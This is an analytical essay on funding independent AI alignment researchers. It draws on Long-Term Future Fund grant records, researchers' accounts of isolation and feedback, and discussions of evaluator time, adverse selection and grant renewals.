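The Coefficient Giving grantmaker recalled about $40 million in grants over the previous year for technical research that used mathematics to seek stronger assurances of safety. The sum covered only projects by people who wanted to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and knew the field's literature well. It is about a tenth of Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants in 2025, though the periods differ. The sum is evidence that ambitious work gets some money, but the grantmaker did not say how much went to individuals, so it is only weak evidence about funding for unaffiliated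 researchers.

Another commenter thought the shortage was of evaluators, because only a few dozen people can seriously assess the most unusual proposals, and they are busy and have strong opinions of their own. On the separate question of whether grantmakers are too timid, Braun said that leading interpretability researchers could review far more proposals than funders send them. If he is right, funders could fix part of the problem by asking more people for advice.

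Some respondents questioned whether ambition improves research. One researcher argued that it can make people less open to interesting directions they don't yet know how to scale up. Another said that the median safety researcher is probably new and shouldn't take on a grand problem. Braun agreed that new researchers benefit from narrow projects with quick feedback. He also said he hadn't meant that grantmakers could easily correct the incentives, which he thought were probably similar in every field.

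Leaving an institution doesn't free a researcher from incentives either. A commenter on Steiner's post, who had funding for a year or two, described avoiding textbooks, courses and other useful projects because only research would help them get the next grant or job. They also said the field had no clear plan for long-term funding outside the large laboratories. A one-year grant may therefore encourage caution much as a job does, while a five-year grant would give the researcher more freedom but the funder fewer chances to end support.

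A participant in the LTFF's 2020 Q&A thought it would help the field's reputation if most safety researchers worked at universities or other respected institutions, but wanted a minority to be free of the pressures there. On this view, the first few unaffiliated researchers add much more than the hundredth.

### Good ideas that need an institution

Even a promising agenda pursued by one researcher can stay too small to matter. The people behind FAR, an alignment organization, argued that the field pursued only a few agendas at scale, while individuals and teams of two or three pursued many others on a small scale. They thought these smaller agendas included valuable ideas that nobody was developing because they lacked institutional support. Large organizations had good reasons to concentrate on their own plans.

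FAR hired engineers, junior scientists and communication specialists to work on agendas led by outsiders, and planned to put more money into the agendas that succeeded. This approach draws on the wide range of ideas that individuals produce, but spends the money on staff to support them. A funder who pays only for more individuals might get more ideas without helping any of them develop.

A participant in the LTFF session pointed out that the founders of the first AI safety organizations had no mentors in AI safety, and described an organization as a "crystalized collaboration" of people who had previously worked independently. If so, individual grants may produce the next organizations. But people who worked alone and achieved little are much harder to identify than the founders who succeeded, so these examples may overstate how often independent work leads to an organization.

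Other critics want the field to leave its preparadigmatic stage as soon as possible. They argue that researchers should turn vague agendas into concrete problems that reviewers at academic conferences can judge. Reviews and citations would then give researchers some evidence of progress, and clearer problems would attract more academics.

Supporters of theoretical work reply that the problems on which researchers can get good feedback may not be the dangerous ones. AI companies will probably work anyway on failures that researchers can see in today's systems, but a failure that appears only in much more capable systems gives researchers little to measure in advance. The two sides disagree largely over whether progress on measurable problems will eventually help with the others.

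### How far the premise holds in 2026

The field has become much more experimental since Wentworth and Steiner wrote. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organizes 800 links into many agendas. It estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, which adjusts models in response to their outputs, and that 10 to 50 work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

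These estimates support the claim that staff are concentrated, at least at AI companies. But companies need iterative alignment for their products and would pay for it regardless of what philanthropists did. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and mostly covered work that researchers can already write up as papers, so the review probably misses some early or unusual ideas.

Some of the move towards measurable problems was deliberate. DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how a team gave up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now works on tasks where it can measure progress, tries the simplest methods first, and reports that this approach already looks more promising. It may have changed course because of what it learned from years of experiments, or because of the pressure towards safe topics that Braun described. A funder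 would need to know which before paying outsiders to continue the abandoned work.

AI agents have also made separate attempts much cheaper when a computer can score the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that each attempt closed between the weak teacher and a strong model with proper training.

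According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. The agents had recovered 97% after another five days and 800 cumulative hours of work. The agents' work cost about $18,000, less than a fifth of a year's funding for the low-paid outsider.

The agents' attempts were also correlated. Up to Speed's *Import AI 454*, a summary of a newsletter, reports that people had to direct the agents to keep them from converging on a few ideas. Their methods also failed to carry over to the models Anthropic uses in its products. Other agents have since found safety methods that still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, so that limit may not last. On a different measurable problem, Epoch AI's agents fell far short of a recent human invention.

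These results weaken the case for paying someone merely to make one more attempt at a problem that a computer can score, but they matter much less for work on problems that are hard to score. Wen and colleagues write that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers. That is a reason to fund more people, but they could work at an organization that has more ideas than staff just as well as they could work alone with a funder's support.

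The future is uncertain enough to justify funding some variety of approaches. UK AISI warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on later ones, and its Alignment Project has awarded grants to 60 projects. The Alignment Project requires a host or sponsoring organization, so a funder can support many approaches without paying people to work alone.

Choosing those approaches is still slow. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, attributes much of the unspent money to a shortage of people who can find and vet projects. It predicts that a new grantmaker will direct more than $30 million in the first year. At the LTFF's historical average of about $43,000 per grant, that would take about 700 grants.

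## Isolation, feedback and duplicated work in researchers' own accounts

In the probability model, four researchers in an organization could match ten independent researchers if colleagues made each of the four about 2.4 times as likely to succeed. Nobody has measured that multiplier for alignment, but people who have worked alone say that researchers without colleagues can leave errors uncorrected, drift away from topics other researchers need, develop skills slowly, and unknowingly repeat one another's work.

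### How isolation harms research

Daniel Eth considered several of these problems in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 payout report, where he recommended $80,401 for Tegan McCaslin. It was her third LTFF grant for independent research. With the first two, she had compared primate and bird brains and drafted a report on how efficiently evolution and deep learning improve cognitive abilities. Eth thought the questions were important and that many academics would dismiss them as too speculative, but he was not sure that working independently was her best option.

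He worried most that long-term independent work drifts away from the field's concerns, but he saw no sign of this in McCaslin's case and credited her judgement and her understanding of the area. He also worried that independent researchers get weak feedback on their projects and on their research skills. Senior people had commented on some of McCaslin's drafts, but he thought she should post unfinished work more widely.

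Eth's last concern was that even excellent independent research may get too little attention, because colleagues in an organization share each other's work while independent researchers have to promote their own. He thought many people who would value McCaslin's work had never heard of it. A funder who judges grantees by how much other people discuss their work will therefore underrate some of them.

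*Understanding Trust project update* gives a recent example of how hard promotion can be. Its writer, who had funding for both 2025 and 2026, recorded most of a research project's meetings and planned to publish them as videos. But the writer disliked listening to the recordings and struggled even to review other people's edits. The first two videos came out with minimal editing by AI. In an organization, a communications specialist could have taken over this job.

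Late feedback is expensive. The low-paid outsider in the earlier cost comparison costs $99,000 a year, so three months on a flawed plan wastes about $25,000. If someone points out the flaw after two weeks, the waste is under $4,000.

A little mentoring may prevent much of that waste. Despite his doubts about long-term independent work, Adam Gleave recommended Adam Shimi's $60,000 grant in the same round, partly because Shimi had research experience from a PhD and wanted to join an organization eventually. Evan Hubinger of MIRI was also giving Shimi about an hour of informal mentoring a week, which counted in the grant's favor. An hour is a fortieth of a working week, so if Hubinger cost MIRI $250,000 a year, the mentoring cost it about $6,000, a tenth of Shimi's grant. However, few people can provide such mentoring, and their time is limited.

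### Accounts of failure and frustration

Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher, mostly from Kagoshima in southern Japan. He writes in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) that he had a bachelor's degree in computer science and began as a research student at the local university. He then worked part-time and wrote software that he hoped would persuade alignment organizations to hire him. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020 at $5,000 a month, the amount Möhn had settled on.

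When that money ran out, the LTFF and a second fund rejected his applications, and he knew of no alignment organization that would hire him remotely. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research projects, accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams. He could not find the money to support himself while he took part, and he gave up in March 2020.

Möhn blamed himself for wasting time and for knowing less mathematics and machine learning than most young alignment researchers. He also lived far from the cities where alignment researchers gather, so he had not built relationships with people who could have vouched for him to funders. Two weeks after publishing the account, he added that his biggest strategic mistake was probably chasing results and jobs from the start instead of studying machine learning for two years. By December he thought projects might have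 been fine if he had kept to one area, because each change of topic had forced him to start from scratch.

Isolation accounts for some of this. A supervisor might have told Möhn in 2016 what to study, or kept him on one topic. He wrote that research always left him doubting whether his work was useful, whereas with software he could tell whether it worked. He thought more feedback would have helped, but getting it took time and relationships. However, his lack of training would have counted against him as an employee too, and the research organization Ought had already declined to hire him. He still stayed close to the field. In a later comment on his LessWrong profile, he refers to the projects "we're sponsoring" at Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor.

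A researcher in London described a similar problem in the 2023 comments on *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see*. They had spent nine months building skills and a few months on independent research, and had nearly got jobs at DeepMind and Conjecture, another AI company. Working alone had taught them some skills, because they had to build all their own tools. But they found it hard to learn how to do research without feedback from more experienced people, and their ideas took so long to test that they couldn't tell whether to persist or try something else.

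They offered to share a workspace and exchange feedback with anyone else in London. Someone replied and told them about a local AI safety hub and an online directory of communities. They had not heard of either and blamed themselves for missing them. At least some of their isolation came from not knowing who was nearby, which is much cheaper to fix than the lack of an employer.

Another participant had left mainstream machine learning out of a sense of duty and expected to be much more effective in a group. They wanted to share routine coding and have a reviewer point out their mistakes. AI agents can now do much of the coding but, judging by the 2026 experiments, less of the reviewing.

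Experience at an organization doesn't necessarily prepare someone to work alone. *Retrospective* is by someone who, after working with MIRI for a year, set out to learn why MIRI thought only its own kind of research could succeed. The writer planned to read, think, write and talk to many people, then stop and re-evaluate at the end of September. When the date came, the writer still didn't know what to do next.

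### Better experiences

Jaime Sevilla got a six-month grant from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), whose fund was the second to reject Möhn. He spent the six months as a visitor at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, and describes the visit in *My experience as a CLR grantee and visiting researcher at CSER* (2020). He agreed on his goals with a supervisor in the first week, went to the centre's weekly meetings, and gave three internal talks. He also sent CLR monthly updates that it had not asked for, mainly to hold himself accountable.

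Feedback changed what he worked on. His most ambitious project, a theoretical study of the best time to intervene on a problem, got very little positive feedback, so he published a rough version and moved on. A short piece on quantum computing put him in touch with a co-author, and they wrote a forecasting paper together. Eth expected McCaslin to get this kind of benefit from sharing unfinished work.

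Sevilla was sometimes very lonely outside the office, and the pandemic interrupted the visit. He thought he could have collaborated more with the centre's staff. But he met all his goals and won funding for a PhD. Most of his research was on forecasting and quantum computing, so his account is better evidence about visiting posts than about alignment research.

*My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (boristhebrave, 2025) describes failures that were much less serious than Möhn's. The writer spent a sabbatical learning about AI safety, partly through independent projects in different areas. Some produced useful results. The writer dropped others quickly and published those that still contained useful lessons, even when the findings were mostly negative. Möhn regretted moving between areas, but doing so can be sensible for someone sampling a field before committing to it. Publishing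 the failures also gives other people a chance to avoid repeating them.

In an online discussion of career advice, another researcher described leaving a job, studying for six months and then doing experiments alone. They said they had learned a lot and found many opportunities, but did not yet have strong evidence that their research was good. To make up for the lack of colleagues, they imagined an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no attachment to the project. They wrote notes of these characters' meetings and sometimes had GPT-4 play the parts. The researcher still suspected that people are more productive in groups.

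These accounts can't show a funder how often independent research goes well, because people who give up quietly seldom write about it, while someone who needs collaborators has a reason to post about being isolated. They also can't show how the same person would have done in an organization. Sevilla, who won a competitive PhD grant, might have thrived anywhere, and Möhn might have struggled even under the best supervisor. The accounts are more useful for identifying what affects how well researchers do, because people with very different results describe feedback as important.

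Researchers without grants may also take jobs outside alignment organizations. One participant in the 2023 discussion worried that, without independent funding, people would be more inclined to join frontier AI developers even when that was not their best option. They feared that the developers' growing money and prestige would make it harder for people to judge their choices impartially.

### Hobbhahn's advice on who should work alone

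When Marius Hobbhahn wrote *Some advice on independent research* (2022), he had done independent research alongside his PhD for about a year and was about to spend six months on AI safety full-time. His own experience had been great, but he thought results varied widely. He began with the apparent paradox that people who can construct a good research agenda can often get a job at an institution, while those who lack the skills for a job will probably do poor research alone.

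He found several exceptions. The clearest was a master's or PhD student who mainly researches another subject, already has some research skills, and takes up a side project or a short transition, usually for less than a year. Other exceptions were people who are waiting for a suitable job to open, want to work part-time, or care a lot about freedom or where they live. Steven Byrnes commented that he had become independent because he didn't want to move and few if any organizations that might hire him accepted remote workers.

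Hobbhahn thought longer independent careers could suit people whose agendas no existing group pursues, and gave John Wentworth as an example. He wanted these people to start mentoring others eventually, since an agenda new and good enough to attract funding probably deserves more than one person working on it. Wentworth had recently supervised many scholars in SERI MATS, a mentored training programme.

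Hobbhahn also described how he thought a typical grant goes. A funder with general knowledge of alignment approves a plausible proposal. The researcher makes some progress, meets unexpected obstacles and narrows the project, perhaps more than once. As the money runs out, they publish an unfinished piece on a small part of the original question. Readers are encouraging, but the researcher is dissatisfied and moves on. This was his guess rather than a count of real grants, though it resembles the late discovery of flaws that the cost example describes.

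His remedies mostly require the researcher to approach other people:

- Write a plan of two or three pages and ask a more senior person whether the project is worthwhile and feasible alone.
- Look for collaborators, even if that means only a short call each month.
- Apply to mentored programmes, which he thought were almost surely better than working alone when the interests match.
- Commit to publishing an answer, including a negative one.
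- Drop a project that would not be worth much even if it succeeded.

He admitted that approaching strangers can feel scary, especially for newcomers, so the advice may work worst for the people who most need it. A funder could help by finding a reviewer for the applicant's plan before paying the grant.

Hobbhahn also urged people to decide whether they wanted to produce research or learn how to do it. A commenter who had tried to be original too early agreed. They learned from feedback on the attempt, but they didn't yet know enough to tell what was new or difficult. They became discouraged and put off further work for a long time. Möhn likewise wished he had studied first.

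Hobbhahn feared that independent research would become the standard answer whenever organizations had no room, and that bad experiences would drive talented people away. The next year, in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, he called for new organizations.

### The dispute over studying alone first

Andrew Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, had given much bolder advice in 2018. According to *Taking AI Risk Seriously* (Raemon, 2018), he urged people with three years' savings to quit their jobs, study AI full-time, work out what to do and then do it. The savings were meant to prevent money worries, and the study might take six months to two years. His advice was for people who could already direct their own learning and were not in the middle of equally important plans.

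Critch thought major donors should fund this kind of study time for people without savings, but he saw that it was fairly expensive and that donors would find it very hard to choose among candidates, especially once people knew that money was available. Someone who paid for their own study would probably benefit whatever happened, because they needed to understand how AI might change their life. But a donor would be taking a large risk on a person who was hard to evaluate.

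One commenter objected that this route selects for the wrong traits. It favours people who can save enough money, are highly motivated, tolerate long isolation and can turn insights into papers. It may exclude people who become depressed when they work alone on catastrophic risks, and people who are initially more interested in the research problems than worried about the danger. The commenter added that many of the field's important ideas were not public, and asked why people should enter alignment so differently from physics or machine learning. They said they had stated the case more strongly than they believed it.

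Someone who replied defended the advice as a suggestion for some people, partly those who would otherwise only donate, and not a plan for the whole field. They argued that taking time off to think did not have to mean writing papers alone, and that it might lead to a job or a new project. They agreed that having mentors and companions was better, but thought the field had too few mentors, which made the ability to work independently "a filter of necessity". Critch himself advised people to write down their plans and show them to two to four people who think differently from one another.

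Individual grants address part of the objection by removing the need for savings, so a funder can back people who could never have followed Critch's advice. But a grant for working at home still favours people who cope well with isolation, and that ability may have little to do with how well they would do research among colleagues. A grant that includes a desk in a shared office would favour such people less.

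### Feedback without an employer

In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 Q&A, Gleave said that sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum helped independent researchers, but that working independently still seemed much worse than working for an organization, especially for anyone who later wanted a conventional career. Another participant replied that the first organizations' founders had no mentors, and that independent researchers now have more support than those founders did. They also expected a loose network of personal connections to grow more flexibly than formal employment.

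The 2023 commenters had a similar argument. One, who had worked at FAR for a year and a half, could think of no other field in which junior people work without structure or supervision. This commenter especially doubted that independent researchers would become excellent senior researchers without learning from experienced colleagues. Another replied that Einstein did his most famous early work under such conditions, and that preparadigmatic research is probably easier to do alone than work in a settled field, but accepted that most of these researchers would produce nothing useful. Both could be right, since the first was describing the typical researcher and the second a rare exception.

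The FAR researcher also thought working alone was risky for a career. Someone who completes a mediocre PhD at least has the degree, while a few years of unsuccessful independent research look bad on a CV. A stipend may not compensate the researcher for that risk.

Forums offer some review before publication as well as comments afterwards. In 2023, LessWrong users with more than 100 karma (points from readers' votes) could press a button to ask for help with a draft, which excluded newcomers who had not earned enough. Lightcone, which runs the site, paid someone to provide the service, which covered editing and comments from relevant peers. One participant in a discussion of the service dismissed it as little more than a convenient way to share a document, and no substitute for scientific peer review.

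A visiting position gives a researcher more support than an online forum, where readers choose which posts to read and have no obligation to respond. At CSER, Sevilla had a supervisor and every week saw people who knew what he was working on. But a visit requires a host willing to give up staff time, so a funder can't provide one with money alone.

### Duplicated work and shared blind spots

None of these accounts describes two people who worked alone and later discovered that they had done the same research. Such cases would be hard to notice, because people often don't publish projects they abandon. AI safety has had a documented dispute about duplication, but it concerns researchers with close ties to one another.

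In *EIS V* (2023), the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper argued that AI safety researchers and other machine-learning researchers were studying the same problems under different names, and that the safety researchers' contributions were less new than they looked. The problems concern how a single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to understand. Machine-learning researchers had studied closely related problems under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012. Interpretability researchers in the AI safety community worked on similar problems from 2017 and came to call them "polysemanticity" and "superposition".

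Casper gave the example of a 2022 paper in which safety researchers made networks easier to interpret by having the units in each layer compete with one another. AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, had already used a form of this competition, and he thought the paper engaged too little with earlier work of this kind.

Casper thought the safety researchers knew about the work on entanglement but made little use of it at first. One commenter found "reinventing" far too strong a word for some of his other examples, and another thought that reframing old ideas was valuable in itself. A third, who had not looked closely, suggested another example, a method for testing explanations of neural networks that resembled earlier academic work.

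Casper blamed the habit, which he had often heard in the community, of advising junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. This has little to do with employment, since unaffiliated researchers can avoid the mistake by reading widely, while everyone in an organization can make it together.

Colleagues may also share assumptions that none of them notices. Transformer reports that safety researchers and their funders live and work so closely together that they can mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas can come to dominate the field. According to the AI professor David Krueger, one reason safety researchers gave for not publishing in academic venues was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. A former OpenAI employee recalled that most comments on draft papers from outside the research team were about how the papers would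 look, not how rigorous they were. As a frontier developer, OpenAI has commercial reasons for such caution, so alignment organizations may do better.

Working outside an organization does little to protect researchers from these blind spots if all their feedback comes from LessWrong, where many of the same people read and comment. A funder worried about both isolation and groupthink could pay someone in a neighbouring academic field to spend an hour a week asking the researcher about the work, as Hubinger did for Shimi.

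## What grant records show about choosing and checking individuals

A funder that pays individuals has to choose the researchers and later decide whether to keep paying them, which an organization's managers would otherwise do. The LTFF left an unusually full public record of how it did both, including application counts, reasons for some decisions and answers to questions about its methods.

### Three to four hours per application

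Asya Bergal became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in February 2021 and announced in 2023 that she was stepping down. Her *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* compares 2020 with the year to March 2023. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) provides the table's figures for the following period. The figures cover all the fund's grants, including those to organizations and those for subjects other than alignment.

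| Period | Applications | Grants approved | Approval rate | Total value | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | $9.1 million | $35,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% | $6.3 million | $40,000 |

The approval rate is a poor measure of applicants' quality, because it also depends on how much money the fund has. When money became scarce at the end of 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) raised its funding bar, the least promising grant it would still make. It estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. Reducing a 30% approval rate by 28% gives about 22%, which accounts for most of the fall to 19%. The fund would have approved some of the people it rejected in 2023 if they had applied a year earlier.

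Bergal and colleagues give a higher approval rate of 37.4% for January 2022 to April 2023. At that rate, the fund's 327 grants would have come from about 870 applications, but its monthly averages add up to almost 1,200. The higher rate probably excludes applications that were withdrawn or still pending.

In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one participant estimated that the fund had about 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff. If staffing was the same in the year to March 2023, and a full-time year is 1,800 to 2,000 hours, the fund had 2,700 to 3,000 hours for 878 applications, or just over three hours each. If managers rejected a fifth of the applications after 15 minutes, the rest got about four hours each. Both averages assume that managers spent all their time evaluating applications, so the true figures are probably lower.

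Four hours is enough to read an application, talk to the applicant and contact a few references, but not to learn an unfamiliar theory and check whether it works. Bergal writes that a single manager evaluated most applications and that she gave them a second look. The managers had other jobs and usually worked less than the minimum of five hours a week that the fund asked for. The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer, but long delays pulled the average up to 54.

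### How limited time favoured individuals

A former manager who replied to Bergal said the shortage of time had affected which grants the fund made. New organizations with large budgets and unfamiliar plans took especially long to evaluate, so the managers were more likely to fund individuals. They also relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions, which gave applicants they already knew a much better chance.

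Habryka had described a similar limit in 2020, when he said the Long-Term Future Fund couldn't properly evaluate an organization spending $1 million a year. All but one of the grants in that November's round had gone to individuals. In the fund's public Q&A, he gave several reasons for preferring small grants to individuals. Open Philanthropy rarely made grants below about $300,000, and many donors disliked giving to people without charitable status. The fund's managers could get good references on individuals quickly, and were better at judging individuals and small teams than organizations. He also thought much of the research suited people working independently or in small teams.

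Of the possible reasons for preferring individuals, only the belief that they do better research would apply to every funder. The gap left by Open Philanthropy might close, and another funder might be better at judging organizations. Gleave suspected that most independent researchers would be more productive at an organization, so the fund's many individual grants are weak evidence that its managers thought individuals did better research.

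The reliance on personal networks is a bigger problem for supporters of individual grants, who want these grants to pay for ideas that organizations miss. A manager with four hours and familiar referees will tend to choose people organizations already know. The former manager thought the fund easily found effective altruists and members of the related rationalist community but was much less likely to notice promising people from elsewhere.

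The former manager's remedy was to hire people with more time and less expertise. Bergal was wary of this because she had found weaker evaluators' summaries hard to trust and felt compelled to read the full applications herself. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* also questions whether a shortage of evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. It argues that full-time grantmakers seldom develop deep knowledge of a field, though it says dedicated staff do help with large numbers of small grants.

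A funder could evaluate an individual more quickly than an organization but take longer to pay them. The legal difficulties of paying individuals could take up disproportionate time, and the writer of the closure announcement had begun to avoid some grants for that reason.

### Staff time at a larger funder

One might expect a funder that gives mainly to organizations to need far fewer staff per dollar. The November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* allows a rough comparison. It reports $409 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and 43 grantmaking staff on its AI teams. The table assumes a full-time year of 2,000 hours.

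| | LTFF, year to March 2023 | Coefficient Giving, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 263 | 232 |
| Full-time staff | 1.5 | 43 |
| Staff-hours per $1 million | 330 | 210 |
| Staff-hours per grant | 11 | 370 |

Coefficient Giving used about a third fewer hours per dollar than the LTFF. Even that difference is uncertain, because the bulletin's estimate rises to 75 staff when it includes a share of operations, communications and partnerships. With 75 staff, Coefficient Giving used about 370 hours per $1 million, slightly more than the LTFF. But the LTFF's figure of 1.5 staff probably excludes similar support, and Coefficient Giving may have had fewer staff in 2025 than in late 2026.

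The difference per grant is much larger. Coefficient Giving had more than 30 times as many hours for each grant, and managers at the organizations it funded then spent time choosing and supervising researchers.

Large funders have also been short of time. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker said in Zhang's 2023 session that only one person at the organization worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. The grantmaker warned against concluding that a project was poor because Open Philanthropy had not funded it. In 2026, *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which introduces a public database of funding opportunities, described independent researchers as often too small for established funders or outside their networks.

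### Judging the person or the project

Habryka often judged the researcher more favourably than the research plan. He had long been unenthusiastic about the directions Alexander Turner chose, but he wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 report that Turner's grants were probably among the fund's best in recent years. Turner did high-quality work within those directions and found more there than Habryka had expected. Habryka thought it especially important to reward research that showed a funder was partly wrong about a direction.

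In deciding on Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research, Habryka relied on positive references and on Kosoy's comments in other discussions, which suggested a deep understanding of alignment. He had engaged little with the research's central ideas and had found nobody who could explain them simply. He did not particularly trust his own prediction of what the research would achieve.

Judging the person lets a funder support a field without deciding which research agenda is right, but it works best for someone with a track record. Bergal said in 2020 that she judged newcomers to AI safety by their work in their previous field, their credentials and references, and whether their proposals showed they understood the topic. She set a lower bar for paying a capable person to try the field than for funding research by people she already knew, because the grant might lead to a whole career of useful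 research if the newcomer turned out to be good.

The best outside check on such choices supports giving weight to experience. Sempere examined 23 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, worth $803,650. Eleven did at least as well as expected, and six fell short. Sempere found too little public information to judge the other six, which had received 36% of the money. The share of grants that met expectations is therefore between 48%, if all six failed, and 74%, if all six succeeded.

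Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. Sempere published no separate success rates for the two groups, and the sample included a YouTube channel and a community centre in Moscow. Still, the finding suggests that a funder can reduce its risk by waiting for evidence of ability. But people then have to work unpaid first, which favours those with savings.

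### Applicants whom other funders have rejected

A small funder with an open call faces adverse selection, meaning it tends to attract applicants whom better-informed employers or funders have already turned down. Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* describes anonymized cases, mostly from the LTFF. In one, an academic asked for money for a supposedly new line of research that a scientist in a neighbouring field said was already common. In another, members of the community endorsed the application, but the managers couldn't tell how the work differed from making AI more capable.

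Other applicants had held a grant before, including one who had produced no results, not even negative ones, and had not explained why. Mediocre results from an earlier grant were perhaps the most common reason for rejection on the list. A new funder may not know any of this, because the LTFF often cannot share its reasons without revealing private information or discouraging future applicants. Some donors told a manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them, but in several cases the LTFF had already rejected the project.

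A rejection by a well-informed fund can greatly lower the odds that an applicant would do good work. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants would do good work, and the fund accepts 24 of them and 14 of the other 70. Only 6 of the 62 people it rejects would do good work, so a second funder choosing among them at random would succeed about 10% of the time, compared with 30% if it chose at random from all 100 applicants.

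Suppose the first fund has little money and accepts only 12 good applicants and four others. Of the 84 people it rejects, 18 (21%) would do good work. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence against an applicant when money is short, as it was for the LTFF in 2023.

According to Zhang, too much caution can also do more harm than good. Zhang once began to investigate minor concerns about an applicant, then learned that another funder had already paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. None of the concerns turned out to be justified.

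A commenter from Manifund replied that missing a great project may be worse than funding many failures. In the commenter's first example, one project in 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing, so funding everything produces +600. In the second, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding everything produces −1,000.

Suppose a check removes 80% of the harmful projects but also half of the great ones. On average, it lowers the total in the first example from 600 to 420 and raises the total in the second from −1,000 to 400. The commenter believed that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, as in the first example. That is more plausible for a researcher working alone on a theory than for someone who would use the money to build an organization or influence policy, so funders can reasonably check many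 individual researchers less thoroughly than the leaders of new organizations.

### Whether weak grants put good people off

The commenter's first example gives most failures a value of zero. In the 2020 Q&A, one LTFF manager gave a reason to count some of them as harmful. A young field tends to attract people like those already in it, so a funder that wants excellent newcomers should fund mainly excellent work. By this argument, even a funder with unlimited money should still reject some grants whose direct results seem slightly useful.

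The same worry came up when the fund considered $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that builds websites and other resources for the field. According to Zhang and colleagues, some managers feared that newcomers who met AI safety through these projects would be unimpressed by the whole field. Others valued the projects' popularity and the help the group had given people. The fund voted to make the grant, as it usually did when one manager was very excited about a proposal and the others were neutral.

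Nobody in either discussion had measured how many people weak work puts off. The effect probably depends on visibility, since an obscure post by one grantee will reach fewer newcomers than an organization's introductory website. Reviewers can also mistake unusual work for weak work, so a fund that tries hard to protect the field's reputation may reject the ideas that individual grants are supposed to find. The risk of putting people off is a better reason to be careful with public-facing projects than to prefer organizations in general.

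### Renewal as the main check

The Long-Term Future Fund did little routine checking after it made a grant. According to its 2020 answers, grantees had to submit progress reports on how they had spent the money. Managers informally reviewed some grants, especially those that were controversial or seemed unusually good or bad. They evaluated past work in detail only when a grantee applied for renewal, because most grants were too small to justify the effort.

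The managers scored proposals from −5 to +5 before deciding, but they didn't formally predict what each grant would achieve. Habryka said writing useful forecasts for his own organization usually took at least five to ten hours, which is more time than the LTFF later had for an entire application.

Relying on renewals limits the loss from a bad grant to the first payment, but a grantee who produces little and never reapplies may never get a detailed review. Some of the grantees Sempere found little about may be in this group, although others turned out to have work that was unpublished or hard to find.

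Logan Smith's grants show how repeated renewals can work. The LTFF had paid him $40,000 every six months for two years when his team published a method for finding interpretable features inside language models. Zhang and colleagues considered this line of work, which Anthropic was also pursuing, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable, because only it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but lacked the expertise to settle it, so even a detailed review can confirm that a grantee produced something without establishing how much it was worth.

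A strong record can also help a grantee keep funding through a slow period. The fund renewed its support for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI risk, with $121,575 even though he had recently produced very little for his channel. The managers still thought his earlier videos had been unusually influential for their cost.

The fund's record is thinnest for grants that paid for training. In 2023 a reader asked what fraction of the people who received these grants were doing useful work several years later. A manager replied that the fund had no public figures but was working on evaluations, partly with outside groups, and expected to publish them eventually. By then the fund had been making such grants for about four years, but in large numbers for only a few of those years.

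### Whether organizations face better checks

Researchers at an organization usually have a manager who checks their work between grants, but the funder still has to check the organization. In 2020 Gleave said the LTFF lacked the capacity to do this as actively as he wanted, especially where it would supply much of an organization's budget. In about a third of the cases where he wanted closer involvement, the fund had declined to make a grant because its managers weren't excited about the organization's direction. He thought a more active donor might find some of these organizations worth funding.

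Money is also harder to follow inside an organization than with a researcher who lives on one grant and has much less to move around. Caleb Parikh, another LTFF manager, recommended $72,827 for the AI company Conjecture to hold a workshop in Japan. He worried that organizations have a reason to request money for their most attractive project, then spend the money this frees up on something less valuable. Partly for this reason, and partly because he had doubts about the company, he treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been.

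Outsiders can usually examine organizations more easily than individuals. US nonprofits file public tax returns, while individuals can often keep their grants private. Of the LTFF's 327 grantees between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 asked the fund not to make their grants public. Most of those grants were for $30,000 or less. Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private because a mistaken public judgement could seriously harm a researcher.

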